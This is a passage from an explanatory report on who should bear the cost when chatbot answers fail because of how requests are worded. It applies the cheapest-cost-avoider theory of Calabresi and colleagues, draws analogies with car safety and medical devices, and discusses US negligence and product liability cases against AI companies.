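|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on many wordings | Developer | Developer, in computing time | Once per model | Large gaps between the best and worst wordings in the small models tested |
| Penalise disagreement between wordings | Developer | Developer, in computing time and tuning | Once per model | Unfamiliar tasks, where the benefit often disappeared |
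| Merge conflicting updates | Developer | Developer, in computing time and memory | Once per model | Answers that are wrong under every wording; no advantage on the larger models tested |
| Fix a template or calibrate the answers | Deployer | Deployer, in testing | After each change of model or task | Differences in how users word their requests |
| Rewrite requests automatically | Deployer | Deployer, in computing; users, if the rewriter guesses wrongly | Every request | Details that only the user knows |
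| Combine answers to several wordings | Deployer | Deployer or its customers, in computing and waiting time | Every request | Errors that most wordings share |
| Ask clarifying questions | Developer and deployer | Users, in time | Every request that is unclear and important enough | Sensitivity to the wording of complete requests |
| Infer intent from context | Developer and deployer | Developer, in training; users, in privacy | Training once per model, inference on every request | Wrong guesses that the user doesn't notice |
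| Rephrase, compare and check | User | User, in time and effort | Every important answer | Repeated errors, and details the user doesn't know to mention |

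## Deciding who should bear the burden

Prevention won't stop every failure, so the burden includes both the work of preventing failures and the losses from those that still happen. Terms of service usually put both on users, but they can go to different parties. A hospital could ask patients to describe their symptoms to a chatbot and still compensate them for harm when the chatbot misinterprets their description.

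### Grounds for placing it on someone

People who argue about who should bear the burden appeal to control, knowledge, the cost of prevention, the ability to spread losses, benefit and fairness. These grounds often support assigning the burden to different parties.

Control matters because it makes little sense to hold people responsible for what they couldn't influence. Third parties are therefore not responsible, but developers, deployers and users all influence an answer, so control alone can't determine how to divide the burden among them. The user's share is also easy to overstate. A patient who writes of "some difficulty" swallowing chooses those words but can't control how hedging affects the model's answer.

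Knowledge is divided too. Users know their own circumstances, but companies are better placed to find out which details and wordings change the answer.

A loss of $50,000 could ruin one person, but a company with a million customers could cover it by charging each of them five cents more. This is a reason for the company to pay, but it doesn't show who could have prevented the failure. Some companies also spread losses badly. According to a review of accident economics on FindLaw, those who cause accidents and dislike risk need insurance to spread it well, and a small start-up may not be able to buy any.

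Companies earn money from chatbots and users save time, often without paying, so the principle that those who benefit should bear the burden could apply to both. The principle most clearly supports sparing third parties, who may gain nothing from the service that harms them.

Fairness is the hardest ground to define. Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972) admit in *Hacia un test para determinar la responsabilidad objetiva*, the Spanish translation of *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, that they could find no complete theory of what people deserve. Still, some questions of fairness are concrete. A rule that makes users bear a model's failures does the most harm to the people whose ordinary writing the model handles worst. Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, treat such effects as a separate reason for choosing a rule, because any starting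 rule makes someone richer. In their example, a right to make noise enriches noisy people at the expense of neighbours who want silence. Similarly, a right to sell answers without paying for the errors enriches companies at the expense of people who rely on the answers.

### The cheapest cost avoider

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should chiefly reduce the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them, as Posner recounts in *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents* (2005). On this view, a precaution that costs more than the harm it prevents is a waste, and the law should place the cost of an accident on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can reduce the combined cost most effectively.

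Calabresi defined the cheapest cost avoider through a thought experiment. Suppose a stranger had to pay for every bad chatbot answer. The stranger would bribe someone to prevent bad answers, choosing whoever offered the largest saving for the money. That person or company is the cheapest cost avoider, even if someone else typed the request or made the mistake.

When it is unclear who is best placed to prevent a harm, Calabresi and Melamed would put the cost on whoever can most easily persuade or pay that party to act. This favours putting the cost on companies in such cases. A million users can't each negotiate with OpenAI, but a deployer can demand a reliability guarantee from a developer in one contract, and a developer can add a reminder to the message box for every user at once.

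Calabresi and Hirschoff turn the idea into a two-part test. The party chosen to bear the burden must be well placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and able to act on the comparison. If one party is better placed to compare and another to act, a court has to weigh their advantages. Unlike in a negligence case, the court doesn't have to decide whether a particular precaution was worth its cost, because the party that bears the cost of accidents has every reason to decide that for itself.

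They also show how a duty to protect oneself can waste money. Suppose a company could prevent a $100 accident for $5 and the victim could prevent it for $50. If careless victims lose their claims, the company may keep its $5 and rely on the victim to spend $50. This prevents the accident but costs $45 more than necessary. Terms that require users to check every answer can have the same effect.

Warnings don't automatically move the burden either. Calabresi and Hirschoff imagine a product that makes the leg of one user in a million fall off. A clear warning hardly helps, because users can't tell whether they are the one in a million, while the manufacturer can look for a safer product or a way to identify those at risk. If users had a reliable test for the risk and good alternatives, they might be better placed to decide whether to use the product. They probably would be if it were a cosmetic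 with many substitutes, but not if it were the only medicine that could save their lives. A notice that a chatbot can make mistakes is like the warning without the test, because it applies equally to every answer and doesn't help users identify the wrong ones.

### An example with numbers

All the figures here are invented. A chatbot answers one million requests a year and fails on 4% of them, and each failure costs the user $50. The yearly loss is

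$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.04 \times \$50 = \$2\text{ million}$$

Users could halve the failures by checking every answer. Each check takes two minutes, which costs $1 if a user's time is worth $30 an hour. The developer could also halve the failures, with a fix that costs $300,000 a year.

| Who acts | Cost of prevention | Remaining losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
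| Users check everything | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| The developer makes the fix | $300,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,300,000 |
| Both | $1,300,000 | $500,000 | $1,800,000 |

Users gain nothing by checking everything, because they would spend time worth $1 million to avoid $1 million in losses. The developer's fix costs $300,000 and saves $700,000 overall, so the developer can avoid the losses more cheaply. But if users bear all the losses, the developer may not make the fix, because it would have to pay the $300,000, while the users' losses and checking time cost it nothing. It might still make the fix for fear of losing customers, if they notice the failures.

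Users should still check some answers. If a failure costs $50, a check that catches half of all failures is worth paying $1 for when the chance of failure is above 4%. If a user knows that a certain kind of answer is wrong one time in five, checking it saves $5 on average, before subtracting the price of the check.

Now suppose one missing fact causes all the failures the fix would prevent, and users could type that fact in five seconds. At $30 an hour, typing it costs about four cents per request, or $42,000 for the million requests. Users would save the same $1 million for much less than the developer's $300,000, which makes them the cheaper avoiders.

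This holds only if users know that the fact matters. If a share $s$ of them type it, the net saving is about $s \times \$958{,}000$, compared with $700,000 from the developer's fix. Users therefore remain the cheaper avoiders only if at least 73% of them supply the fact. If fewer would think of it, the cheapest solution may be for the deployer, who knows the system, to add a question to the chat window once. Users, who know their own situation, can then answer it in a few seconds.

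Real cases rarely have such clear figures. Posner complains that Calabresi relied on reasoning where he needed data. *The Economics of Strict Liability* summarises a stronger objection from the economist Mario Rizzo, who argues that technology changes too much for courts to identify the cheaper avoider at all. This is a serious objection for language models, since a new version can make last year's careful prompting unnecessary. But Rizzo favours strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it took care, so his doubts about the calculation don't support blaming users.

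### What happened with cars

According to an article from the Cato Institute, people who misused a product or knowingly faced an obvious danger usually bore their own losses under the traditional rules of product liability. Early road-safety campaigns likewise focused on drivers. In 1966 the US Congress passed a law allowing the federal government to set safety standards for new cars, and design became a much larger part of road safety.

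Calabresi and Hirschoff explain why it can make sense to put the burden on carmakers even when drivers cause most crashes. A car that protects people in a crash may reduce the cost of accidents more cheaply than another attempt to stop drivers making mistakes. A driver can therefore be at fault for a crash while the carmaker is the cheapest avoider of the injuries. Similarly, when a user writes a careless message about chest pain, the developer can still be best placed to prevent the harm by making the model mention emergency care first.

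The change left drivers with plenty of responsibility, and people still dispute how much drivers should have. A later Cato Institute article proposes making carmakers liable for crashes on public roads, partly because drivers are poorly equipped to weigh the costs and benefits of safety. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), Cooper, Laufer and colleagues warn that companies can use "the human user as scapegoat" when the real problem is an unclear interface or a misleading account of what a system does, and they give Tesla's Autopilot as an example.

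The comparison with cars has limits. A seat belt protects people in many kinds of crash, whoever caused it, but no single safeguard protects users from wrong answers about drug doses, visas and code. Crashes are also hard to miss, so governments can count them and see whether a design helps, whereas someone who follows bad advice may never find out that it was bad. Drivers also have to pass a test, but few people would want to require one for asking a chatbot everyday questions.

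### What medical-device makers must do

Medical device makers work under a stricter idea of foreseeable mistakes. *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, uses the term "use error" where most people would say "user error". A use error is something a user does or fails to do that the manufacturer did not expect. It must lead to a result that the user did not expect, that caused or could have caused harm, and that did not stem solely from a device failure. The definition doesn't depend on whether the user was careless. MedDeviceGuide gives a similar definition from IEC 62366-1, the current form of an international standard first issued in 2007. Newman (2019), an engineer in the field, writes that manufacturers must treat a use error as a defect, just like a broken component.

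The FDA aims to remove such errors through design or reduce them as far as possible. It excludes abnormal use, its term for deliberate sabotage or recklessness that no reasonable design could control. The guidance isn't binding, but in slides with the same title, FDA staff members Hoste, Feng and Wiyor trace it to a regulation that required designs to meet the needs of users and patients. The Johner Institute, a consultancy, explains that an international quality standard, ISO 13485, replaces that regulation.

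The FDA tells manufacturers to give more weight to how serious the harm from a use error could be, because the probability of the error is very hard to estimate. A chatbot company could apply the same principle to questions about chest pain without first finding out how many people word them badly. The FDA also lists less need for manuals and training among the benefits of good design. By that standard, a chatbot still has a design problem if its makers must keep teaching customers how to ask questions.

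The FDA's guidance on changes to a device is also relevant, because developers update models so often. Al-Faruque (2026), in *FDA provides additional examples, clarity in human factors guidance*, reports on the final version from May 2026, which covers what manufacturers should submit. If a change affects a task where mistakes could cause serious harm, the manufacturer can sometimes skip new tests with users, but it should provide objective evidence that the existing safeguards still work. A deployer of a medical chatbot could provide similar evidence after each model update.

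The comparison works less well for a general-purpose chatbot. The maker of an insulin pump can list its users, where they will use it and the tasks they must get right, then watch people try those tasks. The developer of a model that writes poems, code and legal letters has no such list, but a deployer that turns the model into a symptom checker does, so the duty fits the deployer better. The term "use error" also implies that the user did something unexpected. A patient who describes a headache in ordinary words has done what the developer expected, so if the model handles those words badly, the fault is closer to a device failure.

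### Objections to moving the burden to companies

Users may become careless if someone else pays for their losses. A document in the Reagan Library argues that when users can avoid an accident more cheaply than the maker, compensating them for every loss discourages the best precaution. Posner notes that compensation schemes for injured workers may have increased injuries by making workers less careful. This is a good reason not to compensate a programmer who could have run the code and didn't bother. That reason is weaker for a patient, who has strong reasons to avoid a brain haemorrhage whatever the compensation. Calabresi and Hirschoff add that carelessness is predictable. An employer who knows that workers are sometimes careless can buy machines that are harder to misuse, and a deployer can make it harder for users to leave out an important fact.

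Companies would also pass their costs on to customers. In the numerical example, the fix costs 30 cents per request and compensation for the remaining failures costs another dollar, so prices might rise by $1.30. Users were already losing an average of $2 per request, so they would be better off on average as long as handling the claims cost less than 70 cents per request. But people who ask only for birthday poems would help to pay for mistakes in medical advice. Charging more for risky requests would avoid this, as Calabresi and Hirschoff suggest for risky products, though it could price out people who have no doctor to ask.

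A more serious danger is that companies would refuse useful tasks. Suppose an answer is worth $3 to a user and carries an expected loss of $2. It is worth giving, but a company that earns ten cents from it and must pay the $2 will refuse. The user then goes without the answer, and nobody records a failure. Calabresi and Hirschoff saw a similar problem with medicines, where liability might reduce the number of manufacturers or their output. They preferred public subsidies to abolishing liability. For chatbots, it would also help to limit a company's burden to failures that it or another company could have prevented at reasonable cost, and to harm from services that companies promote for serious decisions.

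Developers can fairly say that they can't foresee every use of a general-purpose model. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge the gap between a model built for many purposes and its use for one of them, but they think the developer may share the blame if it left the intended use unclear. A ban in the terms of service doesn't make a use unforeseeable. Calabresi and Hirschoff observe that manufacturers forbid many uses they expect, and that some uses nobody has forbidden are so unusual that the user can better judge the risk. In one of their examples, a warning not to mow near stones doesn't excuse the maker of a lawnmower that hits a passer-by with a stone. Developers can foresee that people will paraphrase, make typing errors and leave things out, even if they can't predict every request.

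### Consumers, professionals, deployers and third parties

The cheapest avoider also depends on who is using the system. Consumers can usually say what they want and check simple facts, but they can't be expected to recognise a subtle medical or legal error.

Professionals can often recognise such an error, and they charge clients for their judgement. A lawyer who cites an invented court case could have looked it up in minutes, so the lawyer should bear most of the burden. But people shouldn't bear most of the burden just because they use a model at work. Calabresi and Hirschoff point out that a customer may be able to decide whether a product is worth its risks, while an employee who uses the same product on the job may not. A nurse whose hospital requires a particular chatbot can't choose a better one, so the hospital should bear more of the burden.

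Deployers decide what a service is for and can test it for that purpose far more easily than their customers can. If the fault lies in the model, a deployer that has compensated a customer should be able to recover the money from the developer.

Third parties, such as the child whose parent asks about a fever, can't prevent the harm and never accepted any terms. Calabresi and Hirschoff would generally let such a victim claim compensation from either the user or the manufacturer, and leave those two to settle who ultimately pays. A warning that only the user saw should rarely count against the victim.

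### A provisional rule

The different grounds support a general rule that the burden should go to the party that could have prevented the failure most easily, given what it knew or should have known at the time. When a failure could cause grave harm, companies should act even if they can't estimate how often it happens.

| Cause of failure | Who should bear the burden | What would change this |
|---|---|---|
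| The request was clear, but the model reacted badly to its wording | Developer, shared with a deployer that didn't test ordinary wordings | The user chose strange wording to get around a safeguard |
| The same prompt sometimes works and sometimes fails | The company that offered the service for that task | The user could easily have checked, as a programmer can by running code |
| The user left out a fact that they knew and could see was important | User | The possible harm was grave and the service didn't ask |
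| The user left out a fact without knowing that it mattered | Deployer, or the developer if it runs the service itself | The user ignored a clear question about it |
| Hidden instructions, templates or connected tools spoiled the answer | Deployer | The developer gave the deployer misleading information |
| The model gets the task wrong however people ask | The company that presented it as suitable | The user ignored a specific warning and had a good alternative |
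| The answer was right, but a program rejected its form | Whoever designed the program or its required format | The user changed a format that they knew the program needed |
| The user asked for something deceptive and got it | User | The model added false claims that the user hadn't requested and couldn't easily detect |

When the cause is unknown, the company that runs the service should investigate, because it has the records and can cheaply repeat the request hundreds of times. Until it has investigated, it has no good basis for blaming the prompt.

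Cooper and colleagues describe how companies might excuse random failures. If a system that looks for tumours is 94% accurate, its developers can say that each missed tumour falls within the expected error rate. But people chose to release the system with that error rate, and knowing how many errors to expect is a reason to plan for them.

Under this rule, the participant who typed "terrible headache" would bear the burden of leaving out its sudden onset only if the service had asked about it and the participant had ignored the question.

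## Judging a negligence or product liability claim

A fair rule for sharing the burden doesn't determine whether injured people would win in court. US courts ask narrower questions, and the answers vary by state because most come from state law. In the earlier example, a cancer patient stayed at home after a chatbot misjudged a hedged message about "some difficulty" swallowing. Suppose the delay in treatment caused serious harm, and the patient sues the company that trained the model and runs the chatbot. The company still says the message was too vague.

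The patient could bring two main kinds of claim. For negligence, they would have to show that the company was careless. For strict product liability, they would have to show that the product was defective, but the company could be liable even if it had been careful. Both claims also require proof that the failure caused the harm.

As of early December 2026, no US court appears to have decided whether a company can blame an injury on a user's innocent choice of words. But courts have dealt with several parts of the problem, and companies have already made related arguments about users.

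### Securing the evidence

The patient's lawyer should start with the chat log. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case in Georgia, OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) uses the logs to reconstruct what happened. In May 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl pasted parts of a new lawsuit into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. In a second conversation, he gave it a link to the lawsuit instead, and ChatGPT replied that it couldn't open links. When he sent the same link again, it claimed to have read the document and described accusations of embezzlement. It later named the accused as Mark Walters, a radio host who had no part in the lawsuit.

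These logs help identify the cause. Riehl's second request differed from the first in more than wording, because the link gave the model none of the text. But the model had detected the problem once before it made up an answer, so the missing text doesn't excuse the made-up answer.

OpenAI also identified the model as GPT-3.5 Turbo and pointed out that Riehl and Walters had re-entered the same words the next day without getting the error. Those results are weak evidence that the error was a fluke. If the error occurred on 20% of runs and each of them tried once, there would be a 64% chance that neither would see it.

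| Evidence | What it could show in the patient's case | How the company might challenge it |
|---|---|---|
| The full log | The exact wording, any questions or warnings from the chatbot, and what the patient wrote next | The patient has quoted only the helpful parts |
| The exact model version, settings and hidden instructions | That later tests use the system the patient used | The company has changed or retired that version |
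| Repeated runs of the same message | Whether the bad advice was typical or rare | There were too few runs, or they left out earlier messages |
| Other wordings, fixed before testing to avoid hindsight | Whether hedging changes the advice | The wordings differ in meaning, or patients don't write that way |

The company holds most of this evidence. In one San Francisco case, a judge ordered OpenAI to give a woman's lawyers her ex-boyfriend's chat logs after she said he would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. A log is easier to keep than a working copy of an old model, so the patient's lawyer should ask the company early to preserve the model version as well.

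### Whether a chatbot is a product

Strict product liability developed for physical goods, and courts have been reluctant to apply it to information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia. A federal appeals court held that product liability law didn't cover the ideas in the book. It distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, because they were technical tools, more like a compass.

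A federal judge in Florida made a similar distinction in 2025, in a case about a teenager's death after conversations with chatbot characters on Character.AI. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* quotes the ruling, which treated the app as a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes the same distinction between content and design, where design includes a chatbot's defaults and lack of safeguards.

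This distinction makes evidence of prompt sensitivity valuable to the patient. A single bad reply looks like an error in content, much like a mistake in the mushroom book. But if tests show that the chatbot withdraws sound advice whenever patients hedge, the patient can argue that the fault lies in how the system works. The company could still answer that every complaint about a chatbot's advice is a complaint about content, and the Florida ruling doesn't settle that question.

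OpenAI has told another Florida federal court that ChatGPT can't be considered a product at all, as Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports. At an early stage, a plaintiff may need only to allege that it is one. In *Argast vs Uber Technologies Inc* (McLaughlin, 2023), a tentative ruling, a California trial judge let the claim proceed on the allegation that Uber's app was a product and left the proof for later. The judge also noted that written trial court rulings set no precedent, so such early wins don't bind other judges.

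The patient could avoid the issue by suing for negligence, which doesn't require a product. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. Product liability generally covers injury and property damage, so someone who lost only money because of a badly drafted contract would usually need a different claim, such as misrepresentation.

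### What care the company owed

In a negligence claim, the patient has to show what a reasonable company would have done and that this one did less. Walters failed to show this in his defamation suit against OpenAI. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, quotes the May 2025 ruling, in which the judge found no evidence of what procedures a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have used. OpenAI's expert testified that the company had gone to great lengths to reduce invented answers, and Walters offered nothing in reply.

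Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent simply because it released ChatGPT knowing that it made mistakes. The judge rejected this, reasoning that it would make OpenAI liable for every error however much care it took. The patient therefore needs to point to a particular precaution that the company neglected, such as testing medical questions in the words patients use, and not just to the fact that chatbots sometimes fail.

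Goldman, a law professor, worries that OpenAI in effect sets the industry standard against which courts would judge it. But following common practice isn't a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for not carrying working radios, although most of the industry didn't carry them either. Even voluntary official guidance on testing could help the patient show what more a company should do.

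Learned Hand, the judge who wrote that opinion, later expressed the idea of reasonable care as a formula. Failing to take a precaution is negligent when

$$B < P \times L$$

where $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $P$ the probability of the harm it would prevent and $L$ the size of that harm. Suppose the chatbot receives 10,000 hedged messages about serious symptoms a year, and a change costing $300,000 would cut its failure rate on them from 40% to 10%. That would prevent 3,000 wrong answers. If one in 300 of these leads to an injury costing $100,000, the change would prevent $1 million of harm, so it would be careless not to make it. Juries seldom do such sums, but the failure rates would give them a way to judge whether the company's inaction was reasonable.

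The company must also have been able to foresee the risk. Its own test results or earlier complaints would be good evidence. Published experiments like the one by Gourabathina and colleagues also help, but only for harm that occurred after they were published. A company that has never tested hedged messages can say it didn't know about the risk, but the patient can reply that it should have tested for it.

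### Whether the design was defective

California courts use two tests for a defective design. Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in a reasonably foreseeable way. The patient would argue that nobody expects the words "some difficulty" to change whether the model recommends seeing a doctor for a week of painful swallowing. Most physicians in the experiment recommended a visit for both versions, which supports this argument.

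The company would probably argue that ordinary people have no settled expectations about how a language model handles hedging. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court limited the consumer expectations test to cases where users' everyday experience lets them judge how safe the design should be. The company would also point to its warnings that the model can make mistakes.

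Under the other test, once the patient shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the benefits of the design outweigh its risks. The jury can consider how serious and likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible at the time, and what that design would have cost or made worse. Many other states require more of the injured person, who must show that the company could have used a reasonable alternative design.

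The alternative chatbot might be trained on more varied wordings, ask whether the patient can still drink, or always advise seeing a doctor after a week of painful swallowing. The patient's expert should test the original and altered systems on the same wordings, and also on messages from people who don't need care, because a system that sends everyone to a doctor would pass the first test and still be a poor design. Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* (2026) reports that Robin Feldman, a law professor at UC Law San Francisco, likewise expects courts to weigh an alleged defect against the effect of fixing it.

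A patient can make only limited use of evidence that a newer model handles the message well. Federal courts don't let plaintiffs use a later improvement to prove negligence or a defect, though they may admit it to show that a safer design was feasible if the company denies that it was. California's courts are more willing to admit such evidence in strict liability cases. Either way, the patient needs to show that the improvement was possible when the chatbot gave its advice.

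### Whether the defect caused the harm

The patient has to prove causation on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely than not. One part of this is whether a safer design would have given better advice. If the actual design fails on a share $f_1$ of runs with the patient's message and the safer one on a share $f_0$, the chance that the safer design would have prevented this particular failure is at least

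$$\frac{f_1-f_0}{f_1}$$

If the safer design cuts the failure rate from 40% to 10%, the chance that it would have prevented the bad answer is at least 75%, which is enough to show causation. If it cuts the rate only to 25%, the minimum chance is 37.5%, which isn't enough. The patient's expert could reply that each answer is a new random draw, so the safer design would have given good advice 75% of the time. The company's expert could say that some messages are hard for both designs, possibly including this one. Courts have used similar reasoning for decades in drug and toxic chemical cases, but none appears to have settled how to apply it to a chatbot's random answers.

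The patient must also show that better advice would have changed what happened. The company could cite the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, in which many participants didn't act on correct suggestions from the chatbot. Later messages in the log might help the patient, for instance if the patient wrote that they were cancelling an appointment because of the answer. Medical experts would then have to say whether earlier treatment would have prevented the harm.

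Two recent lawsuits raise these issues about medical advice. According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT's inaccurate advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that a woman's parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that controlled her seizures. Testing these allegations would require the exact messages and replies.

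### Misuse is a different defence

A company that pleads misuse argues that the person should not have used the product in that way. In a dispute over innocent wording, the person used the product in an ordinary way, but the company argues that they should have phrased the request differently. The two arguments are easy to confuse because both blame the user.

OpenAI pleaded misuse in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a suit brought by the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide. The parents' *First Amended Complaint* claims design defect and failure to warn, under both strict liability and negligence. OpenAI's answer of November 2025 attributed the harm at least partly to the teenager's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", as quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI denies ChatGPT's responsibility in lawsuit over liability for teen's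 suicide* (2025). OpenAI also argued that he had broken its terms, which prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*.

ThePrint reports that the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, objected that OpenAI was blaming the teenager for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". Under California's standard jury instructions, misuse is a complete defence only if the company proves that the use was so extraordinary that it could not reasonably have foreseen it, and that this use should count as the sole cause of the harm.

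OpenAI also disputes causation. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company says that ChatGPT told the teenager to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown risk factors for years before he used it. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports that OpenAI accused the family of quoting selectively and gave the court the full transcripts under seal. The number of good replies doesn't settle the matter, though, because a system can give sound advice many times and still fail when someone words the same need differently.

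No court has yet ruled on these arguments. In February 2026, Murphy (2026), in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, ordered that Raine and other California lawsuits against OpenAI be coordinated, twelve in all according to The National Law Review. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* notes that the court in Raine had not resolved duty, defect or causation. In April, a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate wrongful-death suit, which only let the case continue, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The families were still pursuing their lawsuits in San Francisco on 1 December 2026, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

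OpenAI blamed users more generally in a Chicago case. Graciela Dela Torre had settled a disability claim against the insurer Nippon Life. According to Georgetown Law's *GPT, Esquire*, she uploaded messages from her lawyer to ChatGPT and asked whether she was "being gaslighted", and it concluded that she was. She dismissed her lawyers and tried to reopen the case, using ChatGPT to help with 21 motions. Nippon sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that it was practising law without a licence. Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the judge in May 2026 to dismiss the suit, arguing that Nippon should direct its complaint at people who misuse ChatGPT to file faulty motions.

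Dela Torre's question invited a particular answer, so its wording does matter. Someone could test its effect by sending the model the same correspondence many times, sometimes with her question and sometimes with a neutral one about whether the lawyer's advice was sound. If only her question produced the accusation, OpenAI could argue that she had led the model, without calling that misuse, and Nippon could argue that a tool people consult about legal disputes should not be so easy to lead.

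The case for misuse is even weaker for the patient with painful swallowing, because asking a chatbot about a symptom is an ordinary use and patients often play down their symptoms. If the company wants to blame the patient's wording, it will have to argue causation or shared fault.

The case closest to ordinary reliability may be *Craddock v. OpenAI*, which a bridal designer filed in California in July 2026. She alleges that she paid for ChatGPT, asked it to help her contact manufacturers, and sent them incomplete confidentiality agreements that it had generated. Feldman told the Daily Journal that key issues will include whether ChatGPT was defective or the user used it improperly, so a court could have to consider how she prompted it. She also makes less promising claims, including that OpenAI should honour a contract the chatbot purported to sign.

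### Sharing fault with the user

Even if the patient proves everything else, they may not recover full compensation. California reduces compensation by the patient's share of the fault, including in strict liability cases. If the damages are $200,000 and the jury finds the patient 20% at fault, the company pays $160,000. In many other states, a person who is more than half at fault recovers nothing, and in a few, any fault can defeat a negligence claim.

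The patient's conduct should be judged against that of a reasonable person in their position, who has no medical training and does not know how models react to hedging. Proof that a more direct message would have got better advice is therefore not enough to show that the patient was at fault. The physicians' answers are evidence that the message was clear enough.

A jury might find a patient partly responsible for the harm if they ignored the chatbot's question about whether they could still drink, or waited another two weeks after the pain became severe. The participant who didn't mention that the headache began suddenly is a harder case. The answer would depend on whether an ordinary person would have realised that this detail mattered.

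### What warnings can do

Warnings helped OpenAI win the Walters case, but the reasons don't easily apply to an injured patient's claim. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, gives three independent grounds for the decision: a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, Walters failed to prove fault, and he showed no recoverable damages. Warnings mattered most to the first ground, because defamation depends on what readers would believe.

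Riehl was also an unusually well-informed reader. He had the real lawsuit, sat on the board of the organisation that had filed it, and knew from experience that ChatGPT invented things. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) adds that he established the truth within an hour and a half. A patient who believes a chatbot and stays at home is in almost the opposite position.

Goldman points out that if general disclaimers are enough to defeat defamation claims, there is little left to litigate. That would hurt people falsely accused in someone else's conversation, who can't check the answer before the other person believes it. But the ruling came from a single trial court, and Walters had admitted that he suffered no harm, so it is a poor guide to a case where a reader believed a false accusation and acted on it.

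In product liability, a warning usually doesn't excuse a company for a danger it could reasonably have designed out. A general notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes wouldn't help patients avoid this one, and "state your symptoms without hedging" would be odd advice for people who are unsure how bad their symptoms are.

Terms that make users responsible for outputs have limits too. Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI* (2024) recounts that OpenAI relied on such terms early in the case to describe ChatGPT as a private drafting tool, and that the judge refused to dismiss the claim at that stage. California courts have long refused to let manufacturers use contracts to escape strict liability for injuries to consumers. Courts are likely to give such terms more weight when two businesses negotiated them and the dispute is over lost money.

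### When a company deploys the chatbot

A company with a customer chatbot can't easily blame the software for wrong answers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother died. It wrongly told him that he could apply for the reduction after buying his ticket, and Air Canada refused the refund. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's information, which a British Columbia tribunal described as suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website and awarded about C$650 in damages for negligent misrepresentation.

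Air Canada also pointed out that another page of its website gave the correct rule. The tribunal saw no reason why Moffatt should have known that one part of the site was more accurate than another. This reasoning is useful against companies that expect customers to check everything, although a US court doesn't have to follow a Canadian small-claims decision. The decision also doesn't resolve a dispute over wording, because it didn't depend on how Moffatt had phrased his question and the airline gave no information about how its chatbot worked.

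### Lawyers and other professionals

Courts have been much stricter with lawyers who file invented citations. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), New York lawyers submitted a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and the answer was yes. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, writing that using a reliable AI tool was not inherently improper but that lawyers must ensure their filings are accurate.

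In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), an appeal court fined a California lawyer $10,000 over false quotations that ChatGPT had added to his drafts. He had written the drafts himself and used ChatGPT to improve them, without expecting it to add quotations. The court held him responsible for reading and verifying every citation before filing. His prompt was arguably underspecified, since he hadn't told ChatGPT to leave the citations alone, but a better one would have been no defence.

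These rulings concern lawyers' duties to the court, not whether ChatGPT was defective or whether a lawyer could recover the fine from OpenAI. A lawyer who skipped an easy check would have a weak case for recovering it. The same reasoning applies to other professionals only if they could reasonably have caught the error, as a doctor could if a chatbot dismissed a week of painful swallowing.

### New laws and proposals

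California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself in a lawsuit by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law would therefore rule out the suggestion that the tribunal attributed to Air Canada. But it expressly allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people, so a company can still argue that the user's prompt caused the harm. It also doesn't make companies automatically liable, so the patient would still have to prove negligence or a defect.

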